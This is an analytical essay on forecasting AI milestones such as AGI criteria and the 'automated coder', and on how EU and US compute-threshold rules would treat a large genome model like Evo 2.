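A forecasting question with four requirements resolves only when a system meets all of them, but danger may begin with the first harmful ability. Suppose each required skill has an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. The chance that all four arrive by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If four dangerous abilities have the same independent odds, the chance that at least one arrives by then is about 94 per cent.

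Abilities are correlated in practice, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If they all arrived together, both chances would be 50 per cent and generality would be a perfect signal. The real correlation is somewhere between that and independence, and it depends on which skills are on the list. A robot that can build a model car may arrive years later than any skill that needs only a computer, and it has almost nothing to do with hacking. By the spring of 2026, language models could complete long attacks on simulated company networks, while both Metaculus questions were still open.

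The criteria can also make the date too early. Every task on either list is fairly short, so a system might complete them all and still be unable to manage a months-long project. If so, the question would resolve well before AI could replace most office workers.

Questions about one ability avoid some of this. In October, the median Metaculus forecast for the best score before 2027 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 96.5 per cent, with the middle half between 94.4 and 98.3. The range was narrow partly because little of the year remained. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that, over a full year, the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. However, someone still has to work out what a given score means for the world.

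### Narrowly transformative AI

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone prefer to classify AI by its effects. They start from what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Nuclear weapons changed warfare and international relations in this way, although few people would call them a general-purpose technology. Electricity has far more uses, and removing it now would probably kill huge numbers of people by disrupting services such as healthcare.

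Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of change that AI could bring. Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare. Transformative AI would change most of the important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would be comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which changed the course of human welfare.

"Narrowly" here describes the effects, not the system. A general model might transform only warfare, and a narrow program that made energy almost free might transform everything. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2019 survey of experts, similarly separates the breadth of the effects from the breadth of the system. It asks about AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, whether that AI is a single broad system or a collection of narrow ones, like Drexler's services.

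The lowest level is a useful category for people worried about biological design tools, because a forecast of AGI would miss it. But an irreversible change isn't necessarily harmful. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has been almost impossible to replace since the nineteenth century and has done little harm.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone in programming that it expects to affect all other fields. The milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo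 and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. These three dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the milestone would not be reached until after October 2070.

Their simplest model starts with u, the factor by which AI now speeds up programming. If u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the time remaining is

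t = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's estimates of u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, the formula gives about 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on u, and the evidence about u conflicts. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The wait would be 33 months with u = 1.2 and 13 months with u = 4.

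In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

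The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that an AI able to take over AI research can build better AIs, so it would soon lead to systems that are better than people at nearly everything. If this is right, anyone who waits for a broad system will miss the last good opportunity to act. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

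There are good reasons to be cautious about the dates. METR estimated a doubling but gave a range of 1.3 to 3, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the speed of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about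 75 per cent.

The automated coder milestone concerns one field, but the systems likely to reach it are general models that can also discuss law and medicine. The milestone doesn't show that a program that can only code could automate AI research, which also involves choosing promising questions and judging results.

### Whether AGI is still a useful milestone

Yoshua Bengio doubts that AGI will arrive at a recognisable moment. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that the idea of AI "reaching human levels" had become "meaningless". Bengio expects systems that are extremely weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands. He thinks dangerous abilities may already exist and that scientists should therefore test for them directly.

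Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, objects to the term "AGI" as well as the milestone. In April 2025, she wrote in the *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* that the term tends to confuse people because experts use it so differently. She preferred "human-level AI" because it is openly vague. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including a similar one, using the same words to forecast very different things. According to Transformer, Toner later suggested forecasting "timelines till things get crazy" instead. Transformer expects the first society-wide risks to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

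Toner's phrase focuses on what people care about, but nobody could settle a bet on it. Different kinds of disruption may also arrive years apart. A commenter on *Broad timelines* distinguishes between when AI could take over from humanity, when it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and when it has doubled the rate of technological progress. The commenter finds it plausible that the ability to take over would come years after the other two, but isn't confident of the order.

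In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, its author replies that a precise milestone also has a drawback. Someone who forecasts when AI will be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, for example, would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for making AI safe, which was the reason for asking. Bengio's approach faces the same difficulty, since a test of one ability needs an argument about what that ability makes possible.

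AGI remains a reasonable marker for loss of control, which requires many skills at once. It is nearly as reasonable a marker for job losses. Most jobs combine tasks that seem to require unrelated abilities from a machine, so a program that does one of them usually leaves the worker with the rest. A single system that could do all of them would threaten many occupations at about the same time.

Even here, the threshold need not be the one on Metaculus, which includes assembling a model car. An AI could escape its operators' control without that ability, and many narrow programs together might do half of all paid work. AGI is a poor marker of misuse risk because the person misusing the system supplies most of the skills it lacks.

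### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates many narrow systems by use. For instance, a program that sorts job applications counts as high-risk, although the duties for such systems have yet to take effect. General models don't fit this scheme because their developers can't know every use in advance. The Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which have applied since August 2025.

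Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how wide the range must be. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the beginning, suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting missing parts of the data.

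In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions both for models that meet these criteria and for models that don't. For example, it considers a heavily trained model too narrow if it only transcribes speech, plays chess or video games, or models the weather.

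The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can add models below this threshold, but only if they are general-purpose. It seems right that a chess program trained with 10²⁷ operations would be exempt, but a molecule-design program trained with as many operations might be exempt for the same reason, which seems much harder to justify.

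### Computing thresholds in the United States

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A genome model uses all its computation on biology, so the same number of operations could produce far more biological ability than in a general model, which learns biology as a small part of everything else.

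The lower threshold was still high for specialised tools, and AlphaFold would have fallen well below it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It has no separate threshold for biology. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

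The catastrophes that SB 53 aims to prevent are much more specific. They include expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A narrow system could contribute to either kind of event, but the law applies only to general systems.

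New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered any AI model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It did not require breadth, so it could have applied to a very large specialist model. Later amendments replaced this rule with definitions that follow California's, which do require breadth.

### Would these rules cover a large genome model?

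Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, belongs to the family of DNA models that King and colleagues used to design viruses. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter for each letter, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

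| Rule | State in late 2026 | Operations | Does it require breadth? | Would it cover Evo 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | 10²³, as a guide | Yes | Probably not |
| US order, biological threshold | Revoked | 10²³ | Less than the others | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Yes | No |

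Training Evo 2 took about 22 times the computation in the American order's threshold for biological models, so its developers would have had to report it. That computation is also well above the European figure, but Evo 2 generates DNA, not language, images or video. The recital supports treating it as general, because it has far more than a billion parameters and its developers trained it by self-supervision. Lawyers could also argue about whether predicting the effects of mutations and designing whole genomes are distinct tasks or one task in different forms. Judging by its weather and chess examples, the Commission would probably call Evo 2 narrow. Even if it didn't, the Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

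Evo 2 used about 1/45 of the computation needed to reach the threshold in California and New York. A successor with 50 times as much computation would pass it, but its developers could still argue that they had trained it only on DNA and had not designed it for generality of output. They could not have made that argument under New York's original definition if the training had cost enough.

Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data, but a developer who included them would face the same thresholds. DNA screening would be more useful in that case, because it applies whether a person, a genome model or a chatbot designed the sequence.
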